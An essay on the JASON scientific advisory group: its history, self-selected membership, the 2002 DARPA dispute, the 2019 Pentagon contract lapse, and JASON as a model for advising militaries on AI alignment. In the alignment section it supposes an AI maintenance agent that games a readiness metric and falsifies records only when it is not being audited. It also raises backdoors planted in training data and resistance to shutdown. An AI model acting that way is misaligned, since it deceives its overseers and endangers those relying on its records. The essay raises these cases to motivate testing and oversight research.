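# JASON and cleared independent science advice as a model for advising militaries on AI alignment

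## What JASON is and what cleared scientific advice involves

JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, most of them university professors, who have studied technical questions for the US government since 1960. Its members, called Jasons, have security clearances that let them work on secret subjects, but they are not government employees and spend most of the year teaching and doing research on their own campuses. Its sponsors, the agencies that order and pay for the studies, include the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or since 2025 the Department of War), the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and the intelligence agencies. The name is not an acronym but a reference to the Greek hero who went looking for the Golden Fleece. Mildred Goldberger, a founder's wife, suggested it after the Pentagon's research agency had labeled the group Project Sunrise,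 which the members disliked, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022).

JASON survived a 2019 contract dispute with the Pentagon, though some reference pages leave this unclear. Its study for the nuclear weapons program, *Plutonium Aging*, is dated March 25, 2026. JASON's way of working is also one possible model for the newer task of advising militaries on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend for them.

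### From Sputnik to the first summer

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the US government already took advice from physicists, but only from a few. Holbrow (2006), in *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war*, described the advisers of the early 1950s as a small cadre. In an oral history at the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Marvin Stern, a mathematician in the missile industry, recalled sitting on several defense committees and meeting the same people whatever the subject. He wanted a way to show defense problems to bright young academics who had never seen one. Some might find a solution and others interesting science, and Stern admitted hoping that a few would get hooked.

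John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the atomic and hydrogen bombs, had a bigger plan. In December 1957 he wrote to the president's science advisers that physicists who wanted to help had no central place to work with proper access to information. He argued that the new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) needed its own laboratory, much as the atomic energy program had Los Alamos. Wheeler discussed this history with the historian Finn Aaserud (1988) in *John Wheeler*.

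Project 137 was the laboratory's trial run in the summer of 1958. Wheeler, the physicist Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gathered 22 scientists with Top Secret clearances for three weeks, and military officials briefed them on problems of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The participants produced a list of proposals, including a very large and expensive scheme for sending radio signals to submarines underwater. The laboratory never opened. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research chief, would back it only if the three organizers gave it a combined ten days a week, and Wheeler turned him down in March 1959 because he did not want to abandon his research on gravity.

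The summer format survived. Three younger physicists, Marvin "Murph" Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner, were at Los Alamos in the summer of 1959 and had been planning a private consulting company, Theoretical Physics Incorporated. Stern flew out to see them with Charles Townes, a physicist who had just joined the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that supplied civilian analysts to the Pentagon. By the founders' account, the visit helped persuade them to work under the institute instead, with money from ARPA. In *The Jasons*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky (2006), a JASON member since 1965, said their plan differed from Wheeler's in letting professors do the work while keeping full-time university jobs.

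The group formed in December 1959 and began work in January 1960 with about 20 physicists, mostly theorists. Around 80 percent of those invited had accepted, and Palladium reports that all of them were friends of the founders. This was not quite what Stern had wanted, and when he visited a summer session a few years later, he wondered where the new people were.

### Size and fields

Published counts of the membership differ, partly because they are from different years. The group grew from about 20 members in 1960 to 50 by 2002, according to the Nautilus Institute, a research organization. In *JASON past, present, and future*, the science writer Ann Finkbeiner (2011) put the number at 30 to 40. A news report carried by the radio station WAMC in April 2019 put it at about 60. Members who step back can stay on as senior advisers, and some of the higher counts may include them.

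The early questions were about nuclear test bans and missile defense, which physicists could handle. As sponsors began to ask about oceans, computers and, in the 1990s, biological weapons, JASON recruited people with the relevant expertise, and at one point the physicists took lessons in sequencing DNA. By 2011 only half the members were physicists, and about a tenth of the members were women. Members stay a long time. Gerald Joyce, the biochemist who became head that year, had been a member for 14 years, less than the median.

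### A year's work

JASON works under a standing umbrella contract, which the nonprofit MITRE Corporation has administered since 1983. An agency that wants a study adds a task order, in effect a small contract of its own, an official told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The agency and JASON's members then agree on the exact question. According to Finkbeiner, it must be well defined, specific, answerable and useful, and the answer must rest on equations and scientific first principles. JASON does not advise on policy. Joyce also planned to tell sponsors that the group could not usefully do social science, which some of them wanted for understanding insurgents and terrorists. JASON could easily refuse work in 2011 because it had more requests than it could accept.

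In practice, the questions JASON receives are looser than the rule suggests. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (Kemp, Prince and colleagues, 2024) includes six questions that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, sent JASON for the summer of 2023. The NSF wanted to know what principles it might use to list research areas with security risks, how it might review such a list every year, and how listing an area might affect its researchers. Calculation can't settle these questions, though a physicist can reason carefully about them.

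Briefings come next. On June 28, 2010, the opening day of a study on whether cybersecurity could become a science, two JASON members introduced the subject and then mostly listened. The agenda in CPS-VO's *JASON 2010 Summer Study* (2010) lists a talk titled "Cyber Security — Is Science Possible?", talks by professors on the science of security and on analogies with biology, and two speakers giving the National Security Agency's view. The day's last session, on current cyber threats, was classified. In the early years, David Katcher, the group's first executive secretary, made these arrangements. He told Aaserud (1986) that he also saw it as his job to protect the scientists from bureaucracy.

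JASON's members do most of their work in La Jolla, California, over about six weeks from mid-June to early August. They calculate, occasionally run an experiment, argue at length and draft. In 2004 they earned $850 a day, perhaps a tenth of what industry would have paid, but giving up a summer of research and family time is the bigger sacrifice. Some members come only four days a week or skip a year. The others dislike this because arguing together is much of what they and the sponsors value.

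The report then goes to the sponsor, who may not get the answer they expected. The NSF had asked how to build and maintain its list of sensitive research areas, and Kemp and colleagues recommended that it judge individual projects as they came up instead of trying to keep a comprehensive list. When JASON studied the Army's rail gun, which is driven by electric current, it found that the gun could outshoot conventional artillery but that shrinking it to fit on a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon's research office canceled the program. Outcomes that clear seldom become public. JASON does not formally track what happens to its studies, and most of the reports go into classified programs.

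### Clearance, classification and need-to-know

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much harm its release would do to national security. It also places some intelligence material in compartments, each with its own list of people who may see it. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level.

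Access to a secret requires both a clearance at its level and a need-to-know, meaning that the person's work requires that particular secret. The people who control the secret decide whether it does. The scientists of Project 137 encountered this restriction even though they had Top Secret clearances. Wheeler told Aaserud that when the scientists asked one briefer about a certain topic, he politely replied that it would not really interest them.

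Stern told AIP's interviewer that when he was a Pentagon official in the early 1960s, Goldberger, then JASON's chairman, came into his office furious that the government was paying for a worthless scientific experiment on a satellite. Goldberger was right about the experiment, but it was a cover for a secret project he did not have access to. Stern meant the story as praise for an outsider who could spot bad science at once, and the praise is fair. But Goldberger had no way of knowing that he was missing the most important fact, and a formal report from him would have been correct about the physics but useless to the people who ran the program.

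How much of JASON's work is secret depends on the year and on what is counted. Steven Koonin, JASON's chairman in 2002, said about half in Physics Today's *JASON back in business with new defense contract*. Finkbeiner put it at half to three-quarters in 2011. FAS's reports page, *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, describes about half of the reports as unclassified, while FAS's *JASON Abides* describes a majority as classified or otherwise restricted. Both can be right, since an unclassified report may still be withheld from the public. The summary of the 2026 plutonium study, for example, has "Unclassified" in its title but is marked for release only to the nuclear weapons agency and its contractors.

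### Why a government would want outsiders who can see secrets

Science normally corrects its errors because researchers publish their work and people with no stake in the results check it. Secret research mostly lacks this check. Finkbeiner reports that the Jasons consider themselves useful because classified work is done in small, isolated communities and cannot be sent out for peer review, so it can become unrealistic without anyone noticing. Critics without clearance cannot read the work, and those on the agency's payroll may have reasons to go easy on it.

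In her example, which came from sponsors, an agency director favors a technology that does not work. The agency's own advisory board hesitates to say so and recommends further research. The director suspects the board is being polite and asks JASON. One sponsor compared this to "throwing raw meat to a lion." A tenured professor on JASON who disappoints the director still returns to the university in August with salary and reputation intact. JASON also picks its own members, so a sponsor cannot fill a study with friends.

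I would be easy to make too much of this.

The evidence that JASON's independence is useful is mostly testimony. Sponsors would give Finkbeiner only hypothetical cases. Jasons think they have saved the government billions of dollars, but that figure is their own guess. Sponsors also called them arrogant and naive, though smart and reliably objective. The group depends on government money, as the 2019 contract dispute showed, even though its individual members do not.

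### AI alignment as a military question

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Suppose an air force uses an AI agent to keep its transport aircraft ready to fly, and trains it by rewarding a high readiness rate in the maintenance database. The agent can raise that rate by getting aircraft repaired, but also by postponing inspections or recording a doubtful part as sound. If these shortcuts are easier, training may reinforce them. The agent would then be good at raising the recorded rate instead of keeping aircraft ready, even though no component had failed and no enemy had broken in. A more dangerous agent could distinguish audits from ordinary working days and falsify records only on ordinary days. It would pass every audit, and the air force would discover the problem only when it needed the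 aircraft.

A defense ministry with systems like this might ask an outside body:

- Do our tests predict how the system will behave in use, or only how it behaves when it can tell that it is in a test?
- Could a supplier, or someone who tampered with the training data, have hidden a behavior that appears only on a particular signal, and how would we find it?
- If we train a commercial model further on our own classified data, does its original safety training survive?
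- Will the system accept correction or shutdown in the middle of a task?
- How far can a human or a second AI system monitor it at the speed at which it works?
- When many agents work together, can bad behavior in one spread to the others?
- How much evidence of good behavior is enough before we connect it to weapons?

Most of these questions would pass JASON's test for a question, at least if narrowed. For instance, scientists could plant a hidden behavior in a model and measure how often a given method finds it. But the answer to the question about weapons depends on how much risk a government is willing to run, which is a policy decision. An advisory body could estimate the failure rate and the uncertainty of that estimate, and let the ministry decide what rate is acceptable.

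Advisers need clearances because an AI system's behavior depends on its surroundings: the data it can access, the instructions it receives, and the checks its operators make. A military will keep much of this secret. An adviser without a clearance could study the commercial version of a model for months and still not know how it behaves in an air force's maintenance system.

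## How JASON chooses its members and guards its independence

JASON depends on the government for its members' security clearances, which the government can revoke, and on fees from the agencies it advises. Its freedom to disagree with those agencies rests on arrangements about who joins, who employs the members and who handles the money. Each arrangement protects against a particular kind of pressure, though some protect less than they seem to.

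### What each arrangement protects against

JASON's existing members choose new ones. A steering committee makes the decision, according to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in an online catalog of archives, and Finkbeiner describes the group's management as self-appointed. Members can stay as long as they like unless that management asks them to quit. Sponsors therefore can't appoint their friends, and an official who dislikes a study can't drop a critic. Dropping critics is probably the greater danger, because an agency can quietly decline to renew an advisory board member's term. The government does keep one veto over JASON's choices, because it can deny a candidate a security clearance. In Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002), Roy Schwitters, a physicist who later headed JASON, explained that candidates had to be distinguished researchers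 and also able to get clearances.

Members earn their living elsewhere. According to Physics Today, all of them were tenured professors at major research universities in 2002, though by 2019 WAMC described some as working in private industry. Tenure lets a member be blunt. In 2008, for instance, intelligence committee staff asked whether high-frequency gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, mattered to national security. The members answered that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong" and that there could be no threat, according to FAS's list of unclassified reports.

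JASON's professors have interests as a profession, even when they have none in a particular weapon, so Finkbeiner overstates the case in presenting JASON as the place to get defense advice with "no possible self-interest." In 2019 and again in 2023, the NSF asked JASON about protecting university research from foreign exploitation, and any new restrictions would have applied to the members' own campuses. In 2020, JASON chose on its own to study how universities could restart on-site research during the COVID-19 pandemic. The advice may have been excellent, but a sponsor who wanted a view from outside the universities would have had to ask someone else as well. Members also move into government. Lewis Branscomb, a physicist who joined JASON in the 1960s, left to direct the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory (interview in Aaserud, 1986).

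Members earn a daily rate for a few weeks' work, so the sums are small. At the 2004 rate of $850, six five-day weeks came to $25,500. A professor would miss that money but could live without it, so a sponsor gains little by threatening to take it away. The group as a whole is more exposed because it bills study by study. Gerald Joyce, about to become its head in 2011, told Finkbeiner that "our budget is the sum of what we're doing." JASON would therefore have no income in a year when agencies ordered no studies.

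JASON can also decline a study, which helps it avoid putting its name to questions that science can't answer. Its refusals seldom become public, but in some of the reports on FAS's list, the members came close to refusing the question. In 1995 they examined security and privacy in the planned national information network and concluded that the problems were matters of policy, since the technology already existed. In 2004 they set out to recommend changes to sonar signals that would reduce whale beachings, but concluded that this was impossible for the time being because nobody knew enough about how sonar harmed the whales.

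JASON can refuse a study, but it can't make an agency order one, so an agency that expects to dislike the findings can decide not to ask. FAS observed in 2020 that there was only limited demand for evaluations this independent. Members can choose a subject themselves, as they did with the pandemic, but that works best for subjects that need no secret briefings.

Having several sponsors gives JASON some protection against the anger of any one of them. In its first decade it worked only for ARPA. It then took on the Central Intelligence Agency, NASA, the Department of Energy and the Navy, and by 2011 about 40 percent of its questions came from a changing set of sponsors. The rest came from the Department of Energy, the Pentagon's research office and the intelligence agencies. The published studies include work for the Census Bureau and the Department of Agriculture. But the sponsors' money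 passed through a single contract, and the agency that held the contract could stop all of it. Until 2002 that agency was DARPA (formerly ARPA).

A private nonprofit handles JASON's administration. The Institute for Defense Analyses did this until 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) from 1973 to 1982, and MITRE after that. The nonprofit arranges travel and meetings, provides classified rooms and computers, handles security, prepares proposals for sponsors and coordinates the final reports. This arrangement keeps members off the government's payroll without requiring them to run an office, and it leaves the choice of members to the steering committee.

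The government has also tried to keep companies with something to sell out of the manager's role. HigherGov's *JASON Recompete* (2020) reproduces a tender open only to nonprofits and federally funded research centers, which universities, nonprofits or companies run for the government under long-term contracts. In May 2026, with MITRE's contract due to end that August, officials proposed narrowing eligibility to those centers and their university counterparts. They cited "the need for unbiased research," according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. Such a center should have no product to sell, but it depends on government work far more than the professors do.

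JASON's independence probably depends more on its members' control of their charter than on the manager's tax status. *JASON facilities requirements* (2021), a document for companies and institutes bidding to manage the group, says the government does not control the charter. Officials understood that even moving the summer study out of La Jolla would take a vote of the members. The summer building is on the campus of General Atomics, a defense contractor, which is odd for a group so careful about its independence but probably harmless.

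### The 2002 dispute with DARPA

Late in 2001 DARPA insisted that JASON admit three people the agency had chosen. Two were Silicon Valley executives, one from an Internet-related company and one from a computer firm, and the third was an engineer from the Washington area. These details come from a newspaper report that the mailing list Information Security News reposted in May 2002. JASON's members would not name the candidates. DARPA declined to discuss the dispute, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from JASON's side.

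JASON's entry standards included significant research accomplishments, a tenured post at a research university and a commitment to the long summer session. After a series of discussions, the members decided that the three candidates DARPA wanted them to admit did not meet these standards. By Finkbeiner's account, DARPA replied that it supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and channeled the rest, so JASON could admit the three or lose all of that money. The members still refused, and DARPA canceled the contract.

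JASON stood to lose $1.5 million from DARPA and another $2.25 million from the Department of Energy and other agencies, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated*. Those other agencies had no quarrel with the group, but they had lost their means of paying it.

A DARPA spokesperson told Physics Today that JASON was too focused on physics and unable to adjust to the world after the cold war. "That's nonsense," Schwitters replied, pointing to the biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers who had joined. Several members suspected that DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda, and congressional staff told the magazine that many people saw the move as political.

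Both explanations could be true. An agency can honestly believe that its advisers include too many physicists and also want to add people of its own choosing. But if DARPA's only concern had been the missing fields, it could have asked JASON to recruit in computing and let the members choose whom to admit. According to Schwitters, DARPA offered no such compromise.

On March 26, 2002, Rush Holt, a physicist who represented New Jersey in Congress, wrote to the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and of the subcommittee that sets the defense budget. In the letter, printed in AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002), he warned that letting the Department of Defense choose members "would compromise the objectivity and independence of the group's advice." He added that JASON needed a decision by April 1 to hold its spring meeting as planned.

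The letters' effect is hard to judge because they went to other members of Congress, not to the Pentagon. Finkbeiner gives the credit to many phone calls and e-mails up and down the defense hierarchy. These ended with a polite note from the office of the Secretary of Defense asking the research office directly above DARPA to "see if it makes sense to retain them." The research office concluded that it did, and on May 10 it signed a $3.3 million contract running to the end of the year, with MITRE still as manager. JASON went into the summer with about 15 studies, without having admitted DARPA's candidates. Nine years later, DARPA and JASON were still not working together.

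The members had put the right to choose their colleagues above the contract before they knew that another contract would turn up. That is good evidence that they follow the rule even when they stand to lose something by it. Their university jobs made the choice easier, because each of them risked only a summer fee and the company of people they liked working with. A staff that needed the paychecks would have found it much harder to refuse.

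The episode is weaker evidence for more flattering conclusions about JASON. The group survived because it had supporters higher up in the same department, and Steven Koonin, then its chairman, said he was surprised by how many people came forward. A younger or less famous group might well have closed. The dispute was also about membership, and in none of these accounts did DARPA ask JASON to change a study, so we can't infer from it how the members would treat a sponsor who wanted a different answer. After the settlement, money from all of JASON's sponsors still came through a single Pentagon contract, the weakness that had nearly closed the group, and the Pentagon ended that contract in 2019.

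### The case against self-selection

DARPA's complaint about physicists had some basis in JASON's history, since the founders had started by recruiting their own friends, all of them physicists. Seven of the first members, about a third, went on to win Nobel Prizes, according to Palladium, so by that measure the founders chose very well. But people who recruit those they know and admire will mostly find excellence in fields they already understand. A physicist can usually tell a great physicist from a good one, but will have more trouble judging biologists.

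JASON was slow to add members from new fields, and each time its sponsors' questions seem to have changed before its membership did. DARPA had branched out into materials and computer science by the early 1970s, and JASON began adding members from outside physics only after that, with what Finkbeiner calls "some acrimony." Computer scientists, mathematicians, engineers and oceanographers had joined by the end of the 1980s. Biologists followed in the 1990s, about twenty years after the first experiments in genetic engineering.

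JASON admitted its first woman, the astronomer Claire Max, in 1983, when the group was 23 years old. By 2011 it still had only three or four women. This was partly because few women held senior posts in physics for most of this period. JASON's requirements probably also contributed, since it wanted tenured professors who would give up six weeks of family time every summer.

Members serve for so long that any correction is slow. Joyce's 14 years of service were below the median in 2011, so at least half the group had served longer. If JASON had 40 members then, at most 20 of them had joined in the previous 14 years, or fewer than two a year. At that pace, a group can take a decade to build strong expertise in a new subject.

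Joyce's defense was that newcomers need years to "know who's on the chess board and how things are done." Members who stay also give sponsors some institutional memory, which is useful to agencies whose own officials move on. To address the missing fields, Joyce planned to describe each member's expertise in keywords and ask regular sponsors which keywords they needed most. This is a good answer to DARPA's complaint because sponsors can identify gaps in expertise while members still choose who joins.

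The figures support Schwitters on the direction of change and, to some extent, DARPA on its speed. Physicists made up all of the membership in 1960 and half of it in 2011. The group also grew from about 50 members in 2002 to about 70 in May 2026, according to a government notice, and that growth should make room for new subjects. Members do not all attend at once; the 2021 requirements for the summer building asked for offices for about 40 in residence. The government's count is not broken down by field or sex, so it is hard to know how far the balance has shifted since 2011.

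If applied strictly, the tenure requirement excludes anyone whose career has been in a company, however much they know, and recruiting more widely within universities would not change that. In 2002 this may have deprived JASON of some knowledge of the Internet business. The loss would be greater for a body advising on AI alignment, because most of the people who train the leading models work for companies.

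The remaining criticism is that JASON answers to nobody outside. Its members are often anonymous, as Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) noted, and no outside body approves their selection. Sponsors do have a real check, because they can stop ordering studies from a group that is regularly wrong or useless. But only sponsors have it, and a citizen who thought the membership one-sided would have nowhere to complain. The check also works against independence, since a sponsor can leave over a correct answer as easily as over a bad one.

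### Why federal committee law probably does not apply

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 provides some of this public accountability for most outside committees that advise US agencies. Among other things, it requires a fairly balanced membership and meetings that the public can generally attend. JASON works without such rules, probably because of how the courts have read the Act, which covers any group that an agency "established or utilized" to get advice. Agencies plainly utilize JASON in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Supreme Court rejected that sense in a 1989 case about a bar association committee that assessed candidates for federal judgeships.

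Ginsburg (1990) applied that decision to contractors in *Food Chemical News v. Young*. The Food and Drug Administration had hired a private federation of biology societies to advise it on food safety, and the federation assembled a panel of seven experts for one task. A trade publication and two consumer groups sued, arguing that the panel had to follow the Act's rules on public meetings. A lower court agreed, but the appeals court reversed the ruling in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later became a Supreme Court justice.

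She explained that Congress had meant to exclude government contractors from the Act, and that this panel belonged to the contractor. The federation had proposed the panel, chosen its members alone, set its agenda and scheduled its meetings. On her reading, an agency "establishes" a committee when the government forms it, and "utilizes" an outside committee only when the committee is so closely tied to the agency that officials could strictly manage it.

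Later decisions and rules took the same approach. In 1999 the same court ruled for the Environmental Protection Agency, which had hired a contractor to convene a scientific review of benzene and cancer (Environmental Law Reporter, *Byrd v. EPA*, 1999). The following year the General Services Administration (GSA), which writes the government-wide rules for advisory committees, proposed to judge groups that an agency had not set up itself by whether the executive branch had "actual management and control" of them.

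JASON fits most of this pattern. It works under task orders through a nonprofit contractor, and no agency chooses its members or controls its charter. But Ginsburg's opinion does not mention JASON, and a challenger would have some arguments:

- In the food safety case the contractor picked the experts and was to prepare the final report itself. MITRE administers a group that picks its own members and writes its own reports.
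- The courts' reading can also take in panels managed by semiprivate bodies that the government helped to create. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research chief, approved $250,000 to start JASON, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which worked for the Pentagon, recruited the founders.
- The Act covers committees established by statute. In the defense act for 2020, Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep using JASON "as advisory personnel," according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020).

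The argument from the 2020 act looks weak, since Congress can hardly have established a group that had already been working for 60 years. The other arguments are stronger, but they concern JASON's origins and paperwork, while the courts have mainly considered who controls a group. JASON's position on control is strong because its members run their own affairs.

The 2002 dispute therefore had a legal side that none of the participants seems to have raised. If JASON had given way, DARPA would have been choosing members of a group that advised it. Choosing three people out of about fifty might not have amounted to control, but DARPA could have used the same argument again, and each time the case for treating JASON as a federal committee would have grown stronger. Self-selection keeps officials from packing the group and helps keep JASON free of any legal duty to balance its membership or open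 its meetings. It would have the same two effects in a new advisory body built the same way.

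## The Pentagon contract, its cancellation in 2019 and what followed

A Pentagon research office took over JASON's contract after the 2002 dispute with DARPA and kept it for 17 years. In March 2019 the office decided not to renew it, which left every other agency that used JASON without a way to order a study. JASON kept working that summer because the nuclear weapons agency funded it. Congress then made the Department of Defense take the group back.

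### One contract for every agency

The Office of the Secretary of Defense signed five-year umbrella contracts with MITRE, according to an official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019). Most task orders under these contracts paid for a single study, but a separate program management order paid MITRE to run the whole operation, including the meetings.

Under this arrangement, an agency like the Census Bureau, which may want one study every few years, does not have to find a contractor with classified facilities and negotiate terms. But only the Pentagon office that holds the contract can renew it, and once it lapses, no other agency can order a study, however much money it has. If the management order lapses too, MITRE has no money to host the meetings where members would do the work.

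A person familiar with the program told Defense One that JASON was built to produce 10 to 15 studies a year and could not run on one (*The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*).

The contract that ended in 2019 let agencies spend up to $45 million over five years, according to International Business Times' *Will JASON Group Find New Sponsors After Pentagon Ends Academics Contract*. Inside Defense put actual spending at about $35 million, and Levinson's *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* gave $34.4 million, or about $6.9 million a year. MITRE had little at stake commercially. In *NNSA Deciding What to Pay JASON in New Contract*, Leone (2019) calculated from an audit that JASON brought in about $6 million in fiscal 2017, less than half a percent of MITRE's revenue.

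*JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the government watchdog group POGO, puts JASON's output at 12 to 15 reports a year. At that rate, the average report cost around half a million dollars, including overhead. A small question could cost a sponsor far less. Peter Zimmerman, a former arms-control official at the State Department, recalled paying $20,000 for a review of the "hafnium bomb," a proposed weapon the size of a hand grenade that its backers said would have the power of a small atomic bomb. JASON found fatal flaws in the idea, and Congress soon ended the program. Zimmerman thought the review had saved at least tens of millions of dollars, more than JASON's budget for the year. That is one satisfied customer's estimate, and $20,000 can hardly have covered a fair share of JASON's running costs.

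### How the contract ended

The Office of the Secretary of Defense began a competition for the next five-year contract in November 2018 and expected to announce the winner in mid-March. On March 28, 2019, three days before the old contract expired, the contracting officer wrote to MITRE to cancel the competition. Hilton (2019) explained in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* that the research and engineering office now needed one study instead of several, so a new umbrella contract did "not make economic sense at this time."

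Hilton offered a single study on electronic warfare, which would probably take place around Washington, not in La Jolla. The management order would end without a replacement. She said the government did not mean to cancel JASON's spring meeting, but she understood that the decision would affect its agenda and purpose. Hilton enclosed an amendment to keep the old contract open for further orders. The department later gave March 31 as the contract's expiry date, so the amendment may never have taken effect.

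MITRE took the letter as an instruction to wind the program down and told Defense One that it was "ceasing our support." Pentagon spokesperson Heather Babb told the same outlet that the research office "has not terminated its contract" with MITRE. Both statements were defensible. The contract had expired on March 31 and the management order would expire on April 30, so officials could close the program without terminating anything. The distinction affects how much protection Congress later gave JASON.

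The news became public on April 9, at a hearing of the House subcommittee that oversees nuclear weapons. (POGO dated the testimony April 11, but Aftergood, writing on April 10, placed it the day before.) Jim Cooper, the Tennessee Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract. Gordon-Hagerty ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons, which already had work under way with JASON. She knew only that the Pentagon had taken some action, and had asked her staff to find out more. Russell Hemley, JASON's chairman, told POGO that he had received no warning.

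### NNSA steps in

NNSA wanted three studies from JASON that year, on the cybersecurity of operating equipment, the detection of nuclear explosions and the aging of plutonium. On April 25 the agency announced that it would hire MITRE without competitive bidding to support JASON until January 31, 2020. NNSA "cannot afford a contractual gap," its spokesman said in Defense News' *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save Jason advisory group* (2019).

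NNSA awarded the contract, worth $5 million over eight months, on June 6, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). That still left a gap of five weeks after the management order ended. NNSA placed its first order on June 25, according to the federal data in Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support*. The summer study normally begins in mid-June, so a few more weeks of delay could have prevented it.

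ExchangeMonitor reported that only NNSA could use the new contract. That should have left other agencies unable to commission studies, and Gaulkin (2019), in *A golden reprieve for JASON*, noted that JASON had ten other studies on its agenda for the year. At least some went ahead, since the Federation of American Scientists lists 2019 JASON studies on biological threats for the Department of Energy and on research security for the NSF. Either the restriction was looser than ExchangeMonitor reported or the other agencies found another way to pay. The NNSA contract eventually grew to about $12 million and ran until March 30, 2021.

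Twenty-eight members of the House and Senate wrote to the acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, on May 3. *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA* (Leone, 2019) reported that most were Democrats, but the signers included Chuck Fleischmann, a Tennessee Republican whose district contains a nuclear weapons plant. The lawmakers asked whether the plutonium study would finish on time. They also wanted a permanent home for JASON, and suggested the research office, the Pentagon's acquisition and sustainment office, or NNSA itself.

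The Federation of American Scientists commented that if the research office didn't care about JASON's work, there was no point in compelling it to remain the sponsor. This is sensible, since an office that keeps an advisory group only because Congress insists can still avoid asking it anything important. Congress chose the acquisition and sustainment office, which buys and maintains weapons, as the sponsor instead.

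### What Congress wrote into law

The House included a provision for JASON in its version of the defense act for fiscal 2020. The Senate's version had no such provision, but the Senate accepted an amended one, and the act became law in December 2019. *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (U.S. Congress, 2019) required the secretary of defense, acting through the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, to seek an arrangement with JASON within 120 days. Other agencies with national security responsibilities could order studies under the arrangement if they paid the full cost, including a share of the overhead. Congress also called for JASON studies of electronic warfare programs and of options for replacing the W78 nuclear warhead.

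Before the secretary can terminate the arrangement, the department must notify the defense committees of Congress and send them a report. The report has to cover:

- what JASON studied over the previous four fiscal years, and for whom;
- what the arrangement cost the department;
- a timeline for winding down the work or moving it elsewhere;
- how the loss would affect defense research, where the department could get comparable advice, and what each alternative would cost.

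The secretary must then wait 180 days. In 2019 JASON had 33 days between Hilton's letter and the end of its management funding. The longer wait would give the committees time to object and other sponsors time to arrange their own contract. Congress also required a report every March on the year's studies and spending.

The law has some gaps. Congress told the secretary to "seek" an arrangement, which is weaker than requiring one. The waiting period applies if the secretary terminates the arrangement, but in 2019 the department maintained that it had not terminated anything. A future official could argue that letting a contract expire is not termination. Given what prompted the law, the committees that wrote it would probably object, but the text does not clearly rule out that argument. Congress also did not require the department to order any studies of its own or request any money.

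The department used that last freedom almost at once. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it requested no money for JASON for fiscal 2021. The House added $3 million for overhead, and the final defense authorization bill included it. The 120 days ran out in April 2020 without a new Pentagon contract, and JASON did not get one until March 2021. NNSA filled the gap again. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Renews JASON Contract* reported that in January 2020 the agency extended its own contract for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement.

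Congress therefore acted too slowly to save the 2019 summer study by itself. But NNSA had never promised to support JASON permanently, and its contract was a poor substitute for one that any agency could use. In 2002, JASON's supporters inside the defense hierarchy had found it a new sponsor within weeks, whereas in 2019 it needed supporters outside the Department of Defense, and fully restoring its contract arrangements took two years.

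### Why the Pentagon let the contract go

Hilton's first reason, that the research office needed only one study, may have been true of that office, but it is harder to reconcile with the department's wider plans. Gaulkin noted that JASON's agenda for 2019 included three studies for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, although parts of it other than the research office may have ordered some of them. The department had also expected to need several studies when it invited bids four months earlier, and it never explained publicly what had changed. In any case, the research office's needs did not justify cutting off NNSA or the NSF.

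The "economic sense" argument deserves more credit than critics gave it. Much of JASON's cost is the overhead of keeping the program running, regardless of who orders the studies. If the research office was paying most of that overhead and wanted only one study, it was subsidizing the other agencies that used JASON. Levinson's figures attribute all spending on the contract from fiscal 2014 to 2018 to the Pentagon, though they may only reflect which department held the contract. Congress later made other agencies pay a share of the overhead, which suggests it saw some merit in the complaint.

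However, JASON cost less than a ten-thousandth of the $104 billion the Pentagon requested for research and engineering that year. If the office was mainly worried about fairness, it could have asked the other sponsors to contribute before canceling the competition.

The best-supported explanation is that Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, did not think JASON was worth the money. Government officials told Inside Defense that he ended the contract for this reason and believed the department could get independent technical analysis elsewhere. The officials were anonymous, but they were describing the decision itself, while most other commentators were guessing at motives from outside. Their account also fits Hilton's letter, since someone who places little value on JASON's studies will want few of them and find the overhead hard to justify.

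Others besides Griffin were skeptical. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, told Defense News that losing access to cleared scientists was a problem, but she also wanted to know who had ordered JASON's studies and whether policymakers had found them useful. A former intelligence official recalled coming across only one JASON study in over a decade of work, and said its findings "didn't really represent reality." One person's experience with one study is weak evidence, but JASON does not formally track what happens to its reports, so its defenders replied mostly with anecdotes.

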